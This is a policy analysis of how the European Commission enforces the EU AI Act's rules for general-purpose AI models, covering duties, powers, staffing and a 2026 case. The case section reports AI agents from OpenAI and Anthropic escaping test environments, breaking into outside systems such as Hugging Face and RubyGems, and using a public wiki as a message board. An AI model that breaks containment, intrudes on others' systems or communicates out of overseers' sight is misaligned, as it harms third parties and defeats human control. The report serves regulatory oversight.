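# Strengthening enforcement of the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models

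## What the EU requires of general-purpose AI companies and who enforces it

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it in 2024. Most of the Act covers AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants, and sets stricter rules for riskier systems. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), the large models on which many of those products run, and the companies that develop them. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, but only the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on GPAI models.

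Companies have had to meet the Chapter V duties since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate breaches, demand corrections and impose fines. Whether any of this changes how companies test and release their models depends on the wording of the duties, what the Commission can find out, and what it does in response. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, wrote that the first months of enforcement would help settle whether the Act brings real accountability or stays "largely a set of obligations on paper". Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, described a less obvious failure, in which companies hand over documents that satisfy the law but contain nothing useful about safety.

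### Which models and companies the rules cover

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Act's current wording with the changes of July 2026 marked. Article 3(63) defines a GPAI model as one that has "significant generality", so that it can do many distinct tasks competently, and that companies can build into a variety of products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

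The definition contains no number, so the European Commission supplied one in guidelines. According to its *General FAQ*, the indicator is that a model was trained using more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers) and can generate text, speech, or images or video from a written prompt.

The provider is the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market, whether for payment or free of charge, and wherever the company is based. A company that builds a product on another company's model is a downstream provider, and does not take on the Chapter V duties merely by doing so. A company that retrains an existing model becomes subject to the GPAI rules only if the modification took more than a third of the computing resources that went into the original, according to The Stack's report on the guidelines.

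It is not yet settled whether Chapter V applies to a developer that sells its model only outside the EU, to a customer who then puts it into a product for the European market. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs an online guide to the Act, thinks there is a good argument that it does, but adds that this has yet to be confirmed in practice.

Extra duties apply to a smaller group, GPAI models with systemic risk. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk is one that is specific to "high-impact capabilities" and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because it could foreseeably damage things like public health, security or fundamental rights. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products that rely on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced"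 GPAI models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have them once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the indicator for counting as a GPAI model.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It may argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the scientific panel of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

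Training compute is an appealing test largely because it is easy to measure and a company knows the figure before releasing a model, but it is a rough guide to danger. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that it can miss smaller AI systems deep inside critical infrastructure and catch expensive models that few institutions rely on. Their more basic objection is that the Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to the most advanced models, although many kinds of model can cause large-scale manipulation or discrimination. The Commission can update the compute threshold by delegated act, a procedure for changing technical details without reopening the whole law, but it cannot change the definition that way. Hacker and colleagues note that the Act's wider criteria for designation remain tied to that definition.

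The narrow definition makes supervision more manageable because it focuses the Commission's work on the small number of providers developing the most capable models. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the Commission should concentrate its limited resources on these providers.

### The duties and their dates

Article 53 applies to providers of GPAI models generally. A provider must document how it trained and tested its model and what the tests found, keep this documentation, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI providers. It must also give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. The European Commission explains that downstream providers need this information to integrate the model well and to meet their own obligations under the Act.

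The other two duties in Article 53 concern training data. Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and honouring rightsholders' refusals to let others mine their work. They must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, using the AI Office's template. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) publicly available are exempt from the documentation duties, but must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Article 54 also requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, with a similar exemption for open-source models.

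For GPAI models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four more duties:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise during development;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies;
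- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of such risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people and AI that escapes human control.

Outsiders can check some of these obligations far more easily than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a training summary, but only specialists can judge whether it has tested its model for biological risk using state-of-the-art methods. Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could run tests of very different quality and both claim to comply.

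The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for models placed on the EU market from that day, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) therefore advised companies to work out which of their models the rules already apply to and to record their reasoning. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for GPAI models.

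### The Code of Practice

Because Articles 53 and 55 are so general, the Act provides for codes of practice that spell out how to comply. Independent experts drafted the voluntary Code of Practice for GPAI models in consultation with companies and other interested groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code's three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter sets out practical steps for the copyright policy. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of GPAI models with systemic risk. Companies that follow it write a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how they manage systemic risks, and a Model Report on the particular model. The European Commission lists both among the documents that providers file with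 the AI Office.

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's list, which it updates as it confirms signatures, has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta, as Soares noted, has not signed.

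Signatories and non-signatories have the same duties under the Act but prove compliance differently. A signatory can point to its adherence to the Code, while a non-signatory must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance and submit them to the European Commission for assessment. The Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. It also committed in its guidelines to focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code, while non-signatories can expect more requests for information and more detailed questions. If a signatory breaks the rules, Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the company's commitments under the Code when setting the fine.

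Under the Act, companies can use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Signing a code does not give a company a presumption of conformity, because only a harmonised standard does that. Under this presumption, authorities treat a company as compliant unless they can show otherwise.

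Christoph sees the difference in treatment as useful because Meta and others have a reason to join the Code if the Commission visibly asks more of companies outside it. But most providers of the most advanced models have already signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026), so the promise of greater trust applies mainly to companies whose models fall under the strictest duties. The Future of Life Institute concludes that this makes warnings from other sources more important. Downstream providers can complain to the AI Office, national authorities can ask the Commission to act, and the scientific panel can issue alerts.

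### The AI Office and its powers

The AI Office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. The Commission created it by a decision of 24 January 2024, before Parliament had adopted the Act, according to the law firm CMS. Article 3(47) defines it as a "function" of the Commission, and any reference to the AI Office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce Chapter V and requires it to entrust the work to the Office. So the Office's staff, 145 people in July 2026, investigate, but any decision to request a recall or impose a fine is legally the Commission's. By August 2028 the Commission must report on whether the Office has enough powers and resources, and a year later on whether the EU needs a separate agency.

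Christoph compares central enforcement favourably with enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which has been slow and uneven across 27 national authorities. National implementation of the AI Act has also started slowly. Marcelin found that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries out of 27. The drawback of central enforcement is that nobody else can step in if the Commission does not act. A national authority may ask the Commission to use its powers against the provider of a GPAI model, but has no such powers of its own under Chapter V.

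The basic sequence has five steps:

1. Technical compliance dialogue: the AI Office talks informally with a provider about how it meets its duties, and regards this as "a first tool of choice".
2. Request for information (Article 91): the Commission formally demands documents or answers, and an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply can itself lead to a fine.
3. Evaluation (Article 92): the AI Office, or independent experts whom the Commission appoints, examines the model itself, with access that can extend to source code.
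4. Requested measures (Article 93): the Commission calls on the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. Fine (Article 101): the Commission penalises an intentional or negligent breach with up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office has already used the second step. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

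A provider that fails to comply with a measure the Commission requests under Article 93 can be fined. The AI Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue before each formal step, but it does not have to. The Future of Life Institute reads Article 101 as allowing the Commission to fine a provider for breaching its duties without first requesting any measures. On that reading, the power very plausibly also covers procedural failures, such as not notifying the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers, during the structured dialogue before a requested measure, to take steps against that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

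The Commission must evaluate a model before it can request particular safeguards against a systemic risk, which affects several of the proposed reforms. Article 93(1)(a) lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but does not mention Article 55. For these safeguards, the Commission must use Article 93(1)(b), which requires an earlier evaluation under Article 92 that raised "serious and substantiated concern". If a company's safeguards look inadequate on paper, the Commission can still seek a voluntary commitment or a fine, or in an extreme case ask for the model's withdrawal. To request better safeguards, however, it must first carry out an evaluation, which requires access and people who know how to test the model.

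### What enforcement needs

Suppose a company releases a model and states in its Model Report that the model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, but the statement is wrong because the company's tests were too weak to reveal the danger. For the Act to make any difference, the AI Office then has to find out what happened, judge it competently, compel a correction and make the violation costly.

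The AI Office has difficulty checking compliance because most of the information it routinely receives comes from the companies themselves. The filings on the European Commission's list are notifications, incident reports, frameworks, model reports, and non-signatories' accounts of how they intend to comply. Errors in a report can go unnoticed until someone compares it with the model or an employee speaks up. Deeper access to models for the Commission would help, as would outside evaluations and audits of the companies' claims, and safer reporting channels. The Commission opened online tools for whistleblowers and downstream providers when enforcement began, and reformers want to strengthen such channels.

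Once the AI Office has the evidence, someone there must be able to tell a weak biological-risk test from a good one and defend that judgment against the company's specialists. More staff and money would help with this most directly. Independent evaluators and the scientific panel can supply expertise the Office lacks, provided it has enough of its own people to understand their reports.

Correction has to come while the model is still in use, because a finding made after the company has replaced the model protects nobody from it. Proposals for interim measures are meant to speed up correction through urgent, temporary orders issued before the Commission has finally established an infringement. A power to request compliance with Article 55 directly would also make correction faster. Independence from politics matters at this stage because under the Act the Commission "may" use each of its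 powers but does not have to. Even after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, the AI Office only has to decide within two weeks whether to use them.

Finally, enforcement needs to make breaking the rules unprofitable. Roughly, a breach is unprofitable when p × F > G, where p is the chance of a penalty, F is its size and G is what the company gains from the breach. Higher fines raise F, as do periodic penalty payments, which grow each day until the company complies. The chance of a penalty depends on access, expertise and the Commission's willingness to act. If a company faces a €1 billion fine but thinks it has only a 1% chance of paying it, its expected cost is €10 million, which may well be less than it gains by releasing the model a few weeks early.

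## The first enforcement test: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks on its own) had left its testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. At the end of the month Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had got into the systems of three other organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Commission's powers over GPAI providers began on 2 August. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies in Europe, called the timing of the Hugging Face intrusion "an uncomfortable coincidence", Soares reported.

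By 6 December the Commission had put formal questions to both companies and received replies, but it had not announced any proceedings, findings or fines. Although the case is unfinished, it is the fullest evidence so far of how the AI Office works in practice. It has also exposed a serious ambiguity in the Act. Lawyers disagree about whether the rules cover a model that does damage before its release.

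### From the incidents to the recall warning

The Commission heard about both incidents before the public did. On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that the two companies had briefed them privately and would send more information (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). One official said the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally". The same day, the Commission announced 38 additional staff for the AI Office (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

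The 24 August date for the first formal requests for information comes from Mätzler, a lawyer who had seen the AI Office's approach from the side of the GPAI providers his firm represents. He describes supervision before August as very cooperative. In the requests, however, the AI Office assumed that companies had already checked whether the rules applied to their models, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. It also asked providers of GPAI models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55.

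The requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition cases, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but the Commission can then compel a reply by formal decision. A company that does answer risks a fine if its answer is misleading. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar sequence under the AI Act, in which the Commission sends a second request if a company does not reply and can fine the company if it ignores that one too.

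Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed to Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time. She would not name the recipients, though some were developers of the "most advanced" models. She said the safety request had not gone to every provider, because the AI Office had been talking closely with some of them for months. Separately, the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules, including companies that had not published a training summary or had ignored informal questions. Later reports often give "more than 30" as the number of companies that received requests, but the number that had to answer questions about safety is not public.

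*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists more incidents that came to light in September. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and on 7 September the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report about it. On 11 September researchers published an account of how OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May.

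At a press briefing the same day, a journalist asked what the Commission could do. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen thought the Commission was unlikely to order a recall, but wrote that it was new for the Commission to raise the possibility in public in connection with particular incidents.

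### What the Commission has confirmed

Virkkunen first named the two companies in an interview with the German news agency dpa, which Rhein-Zeitung carried on 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). According to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), she said the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests.

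On the same day, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the first requests covered three topics. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes her list from a speech in Dublin on 14 October: "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Security includes whether a company runs its models in environments they cannot break out of, and whether it can stop people or an AI from stealing the model. On external evaluation, the Commission wanted to know how much access outside testers get and what the company does with outside safety recommendations. The third topic is how companies watch for misuse once a model is available to the public. Only security has much to do with the summer's incidents, which suggests that the AI Office had planned a general check on the leading companies rather than an inquiry into what had gone wrong at two of them.

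The Commission later asked about the incidents themselves. In *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, it confirmed that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about "recent loss-of-control incidents" and that the panel had contributed questions since its meeting on 9 October. The companies had to describe every instance in which their models had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed in their risk assessment, safety and security practices as a result. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which summarises an article by the news outlet Rapporteur, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

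Other details rest on press reports. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating the two companies. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews also reported that the companies had handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office sent its requests because it judged those documents insufficient. The Commission's account of 25 November mentions neither the documents nor any judgment of them. The report that voluntary disclosure led to formal requests in this way has only one source, but if it is right, it is the most important fact in the case for anyone weighing dialogue against formal powers.

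It is also unclear when OpenAI and Anthropic received their first formal request, because the Commission has not published the dates. In September Regnier would not say whether they had received one, and Cornelißen cites a report by Agence Europe that the August requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic were in contact with it. They most likely received their first formal questions between late August and early October, and the more detailed ones about the incidents after 9 October.

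In the latest report, on 4 December, Bloomberg wrote that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson, who replied more cautiously that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

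### Whether the Act covers testing

The incidents took place during testing, before the companies had placed the models on the EU market, and Euronews reported that lawyers therefore dispute the Commission's power to investigate them. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The definition of a GPAI model similarly excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release. Article 2(6) also exempts models that exist for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development", but that hardly describes models a company builds to sell.

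On the narrow reading of these provisions, an unreleased model is not a GPAI model, so the company has no Chapter V duties for it and the Commission has no breach to fine. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks the drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an agent into service because the agent got out.

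Article 2(8) gives Scannell more support than he mentions. Under an exception in the article, the Act does regulate "testing in real world conditions", which it defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data on how it performs. A model that breaks out of a simulation does not fit that definition. The drafters therefore considered which kinds of testing the law should cover and did not include accidents.

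Victims would still have a remedy under the narrow reading. Article 2(8) says that exempt research must still comply with other EU law, and hacking is illegal whether a person or an AI system carries it out. In the United States, which has no equivalent of the AI Act, a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face intrusion, and the Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents from both companies, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit.

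A practical argument also supports this side. To find out whether a model is dangerous, a company has to give it the opportunity to misbehave, and some of those tests will go wrong. If each failure can lead to a heavy fine, companies may run fewer or less risky tests. Virkkunen, however, told dpa that competition could push companies to release products they had not tested enough.

The broad reading starts from Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers of GPAI models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate the risks that can arise from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would be redundant there if nothing done during development could breach the Act. Other provisions also support this reading. The duty to notify the Commission that a model will cross the compute threshold can arise well before the model's release. Recital 114, part of the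 Act's explanatory preamble, says providers should take appropriate measures "along the entire model's lifecycle", and the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat that lifecycle as beginning with the main training run.

Defenders of the narrow reading can reply that "development" may only require a company that has released a model to address the risks its training choices created. On that view, the duty covers risks from development but does not apply until the model is released.

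An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different argument, based on what the model did. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

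The comparison is a persuasive argument for having a rule, because a leaked virus makes people equally sick whether or not the laboratory meant to sell it. It is weaker as an interpretation of the Act, whose duties depend on a company placing a model on the market. The Act defines that as supplying the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a company whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone. An impact on the EU market is part of the definition of systemic risk, but it does not replace the requirement that the model be placed on the market. Governments can punish laboratories for leaks because biosafety laws regulate laboratories directly.

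The Commission has a safer route, which the people who spoke to Bloomberg hinted at when they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU and have signed the safety and security chapter of the Code, so each should have a Safety and Security Framework that covers the loss of control over a model. On this theory, the escape is evidence that the framework was poor or that the company did not follow it. The Commission would have to show that the same weaknesses affected models already on the market, for instance because the company tests new versions of those models in the same environments, but it would not have to prove that the escaped model was itself a GPAI model.

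The exemption covers testing "prior to" release, so it would not obviously protect the company if one of the escaped models was already available in the EU. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined in September to say which versions were available there.

The dates also complicate any fine, whichever reading is right. Both companies disclosed the incidents in July, when their duties already applied but the Act's provision on fines did not. A company could object that a fine for what happened in July would be retroactive. The Commission could avoid most of that argument by focusing on practices that continued after 2 August, or on any false or incomplete answers to its questions.

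For an unreleased model considered on its own, the narrow reading fits the text better. The Commission has a much stronger case when it relies on the companies' duties for models they already sell. It has still been able to ask questions, because both companies are undoubtedly providers of GPAI models. The dispute would become decisive if the Commission fined either company, because the Court of Justice of the EU could then cancel the fine.

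### What dialogue and formal requests achieved

Before August, the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* said that the AI Office would continue its technical compliance dialogues and use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough. The OpenAI and Anthropic case gives some idea of what each approach can achieve.

Dialogue gave the Commission early warning of the incidents. Both companies told it about them before they told the public, even though it could not then have fined them for staying silent. They also handed over documents without a formal demand. By 10 September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. A regulator that began every contact with a legal demand might have received less information, and received it later, because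 company lawyers would have checked each sentence first.

But in informal dialogue, the company decides what is relevant. The RubyGems attack happened in May and became public in September, when researchers described it. It is not known whether OpenAI had already told the AI Office. The scientific panel has warned Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported, according to Euronews. The Commission's later request for "all instances" of breached containment was designed to close this gap. A company that leaves an instance out of its answer to such a request risks a fine, which it does not in an informal conversation.

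Compliance with even a formal reporting duty is hard for outsiders to check. The Next Web reported, as Cornelißen notes, that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks before the company confirmed it. Regnier said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned to take, but he would not say when OpenAI's report had arrived. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the incident "without undue delay", as Article 55 requires.

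The Commission has published neither the voluntary answers nor the formal ones, so outsiders also cannot tell how much better the formal answers were. They can measure only how long the answers took.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Start of the Commission's powers (2 August) to the first formal requests (24 August) | 22 days |
| First formal requests to Virkkunen naming OpenAI and Anthropic (9 October) | 46 days |
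| Virkkunen naming the companies to the latest word that the Commission was assessing their replies (4 December) | 56 days |
| Whole period, from Anthropic's disclosure (30 July) to 4 December | 127 days |

Three weeks is quick for the first use of a new power, and suggests that the AI Office had prepared its questions in advance, which would explain why they were so general. Progress was slower after that. The detailed questions about the incidents took shape only after the panel met on 9 October, ten weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. Eight weeks after the meeting, the Commission had still not announced whether it would open a case. Some of the delay is reasonable, because the panel's experts had been in post only since June and the legal basis was in dispute. But four months is a long time when the question is whether companies can keep their most capable models contained.

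The Commission's way of choosing recipients may have made this worse. If the August requests went mainly to companies outside the dialogue, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had just broken into other organisations' systems, may have faced binding questions later than companies with no known incident. Sparing cooperative companies unnecessary paperwork is reasonable and encourages others to cooperate, but a company should lose that privilege after a serious incident.

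The AI Office could combine the two approaches. It could keep talking to a company while sending a short formal request within days of any incident report, asking what happened, which models were involved, whether anyone in the EU was affected and whether there had been similar cases. The deadline and the risk of a fine would apply to those basic facts, and the more exploratory discussion could remain informal. This would need no change in the law. The main drawback would be the staff time needed to read the replies, though companies might also be less candid if they came to see every early warning as the start of a case against them.

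### Proposals on testing and internal use

The Commission's broad reading of the Act is, in effect, the first proposal for reform. The Commission could write this reading into its guidelines without Parliament or the member states, so that companies know what to expect. But guidelines cannot override Article 2(8). If the Court of Justice later preferred the narrow reading, companies would have no Chapter V duties during testing, and the Commission would have lost its first major case.

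An amendment to the Act would be more secure. Applying all the Chapter V duties from the start of development would burden much harmless research, and some of the duties make little sense before release. An unreleased model, for example, has no downstream providers to inform. A narrower amendment could cover only models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold and, before release, require companies only to contain the model securely during tests and to report any escape that affects outside systems. This would address what went wrong in 2026 while leaving companies free to decide what to test. It would also partly answer the worry about discouraging tests, since a company would be at fault for careless containment or failing to report an escape, not for discovering that its model was dangerous.

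Internal use needs separate treatment. A company may use an unreleased model for months to write software or assist its own researchers, and the model could get out of control then just as it could in a test. Recital 97 says that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that some internal use does count. A model that writes the code for a company's commercial products might be essential to them, and an agent that broke into a database of personal information would affect people's rights. But a recital only guides interpretation, and companies would find it hard to plan around a rule that is only implied. An amendment could specify when internal use brings a model within the rules.

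Any such change would face two obstacles. Parliament and the Council finished amending the Act only in July 2026, and reopening it would give opponents of the GPAI rules a chance to weaken them. The tests may also take place outside the EU, on models that no European can yet buy. The EU can fairly demand safe practices from a company that sells there, but it has a much weaker claim over a developer with no European business, even if that developer's model does damage in Europe.

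Three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, have asked EU leaders in an open letter mainly for firmer use of the existing law. Uuk summarises the letter, which is supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The groups want the Commission to follow up its requests for information with the full range of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about things like computing use and evaluation results.

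The demand for verification fits this case well. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic to list their own containment failures and has no obvious way to notice any they omit. The call to move on to evaluations is harder to apply. An evaluation could show whether a model tends to break out of restricted environments, but it would reveal little about whether the company's testing environment was secure in July or how quickly staff noticed the escape. To establish that, the AI Office would need system logs, internal messages and accounts from the people who ran the tests. McNeil reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations, and here it might learn more from interviews than from another set of written questions.

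## Staff and money for the AI Office

Interviewing engineers and reading system logs takes people, and the AI Office has few available. It employed 145 people in July 2026, but only about half worked on enforcement. The EU portal data.europa.eu lists six units, four of which promote, fund or coordinate AI projects in areas such as robotics and health care. The other two enforce the Act. One handles regulation and compliance, and the other, the AI safety unit, oversees GPAI models with systemic risk. These two units had 71 staff between them at the end of July, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

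### How many people enforce the rules

Published figures for the size of the AI safety unit differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put it at 36 people in late July. A little earlier, Virkkunen had told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 (reported in Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The *New York Times* reported about 40 in late September (cited in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Departures might explain the lower figure, or the sources may have counted temporary staff differently. The gap is too small to affect any argument about whether the unit is big enough.

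Staff counts for the whole Office differ mostly because they come from different dates. The earliest is from December 2024, when the German MEP Axel Voss put the number at about 85 in *Getting serious about AI rules*, an article calling for more staff. The autumn 2025 count comes from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

| Date | Whole AI Office | AI safety unit | Source |
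|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about 85 | not given | Voss |
| Mid-2025 | over 100 | not given | data.europa.eu |
| Autumn 2025 | over 125 | not given | Transformer |
| Mid-2026, before August | over 140 | over 40 | Pisonero Hernández |
| Late July 2026 | 145 | 36 | Stan (safety unit only) |
| Late September 2026 | not given | about 40 | Uuk |

When the Commission launched the AI Office in 2024, it said the Office would employ more than 140 people. The Office took about two years to reach that number, though descriptions such as EUbusiness's present it as the number already employed. The Office also fell behind a later plan, reported by Transformer in autumn 2025, to hire 35 more people by the end of that year, which would have brought its staff to about 160. Seven months after that deadline, it was still 15 people short.

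The Commission's latest recruitment drive will not help soon. According to Politis, the Commission had only advertised the "approximately 40" posts, which are contract positions spread over both enforcement units, and expected them to become available during 2027. The 38 additional staff in McNeil's report of 31 July, published the same week, are very probably these posts, although that report gives the impression of a team about to start work. For its first year or so of enforcement, the Office therefore has to manage largely with the 71 people it already had.

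Even fewer people can test a model. Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity", which implies at least 20 or so technical people. Cybersecurity specialists are well suited to investigating why an agent escaped from a test environment, but they are less obviously qualified to judge whether a company has properly tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models but, unlike the AI Office, has no law to enforce, had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical.

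### Why hiring is slow

The Office has recruited some good people. Transformer lists three who joined the safety unit: Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute. In 2024 the Commission also hired 27 "technology specialists" for the Office in two rounds. But senior posts stayed empty for months. Applications for a lead scientific adviser, who would evaluate GPAI models, closed in December 2024, but that post and the head of the safety unit were both still vacant the following autumn. By the end of July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, as chief scientific adviser.

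Pay is the most visible obstacle to hiring. Salaries in the Office's job advertisements ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax on them. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. But leading AI companies can pay technical staff more than a million dollars a year. The Commission's pay scales are rigid, so it can do little to adjust pay for individual candidates, according to András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing. The UK institute, by contrast, can pay more than the normal civil service rate.

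The contracts may also put people off. The posts advertised in 2026 are for contract staff, and the EU's staff rules generally limit such contracts in Commission departments to six years. That may suit a researcher who wants a spell in government, but it is less attractive to someone with a family who would have to move to Brussels. The limit also means the Office will keep losing people just as they have learned how to run an investigation.

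Commission staff must also normally be EU citizens. This excludes most of the people who have worked on safety testing at American companies, and British staff at the UK institute unless they also have an EU passport. The UK institute advertises that it can take "nearly all nationalities" for many technical roles. The Commission is also under pressure to balance the 27 EU nationalities among its staff. Baneth doubted that any formal rule requires this and attributed it to "an implicit political desire" for a mix of perspectives. Even an informal preference can slow hiring if the three best candidates for a small unit come from the same country.

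Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, thinks the problem would remain even with more posts, because "the pool of European nationality AI talent is very small". Many people in that pool have moved to the United States, or to cities with a large AI industry such as London and Paris. Hiring takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. At least two people left the Office for the UK institute in 2025.

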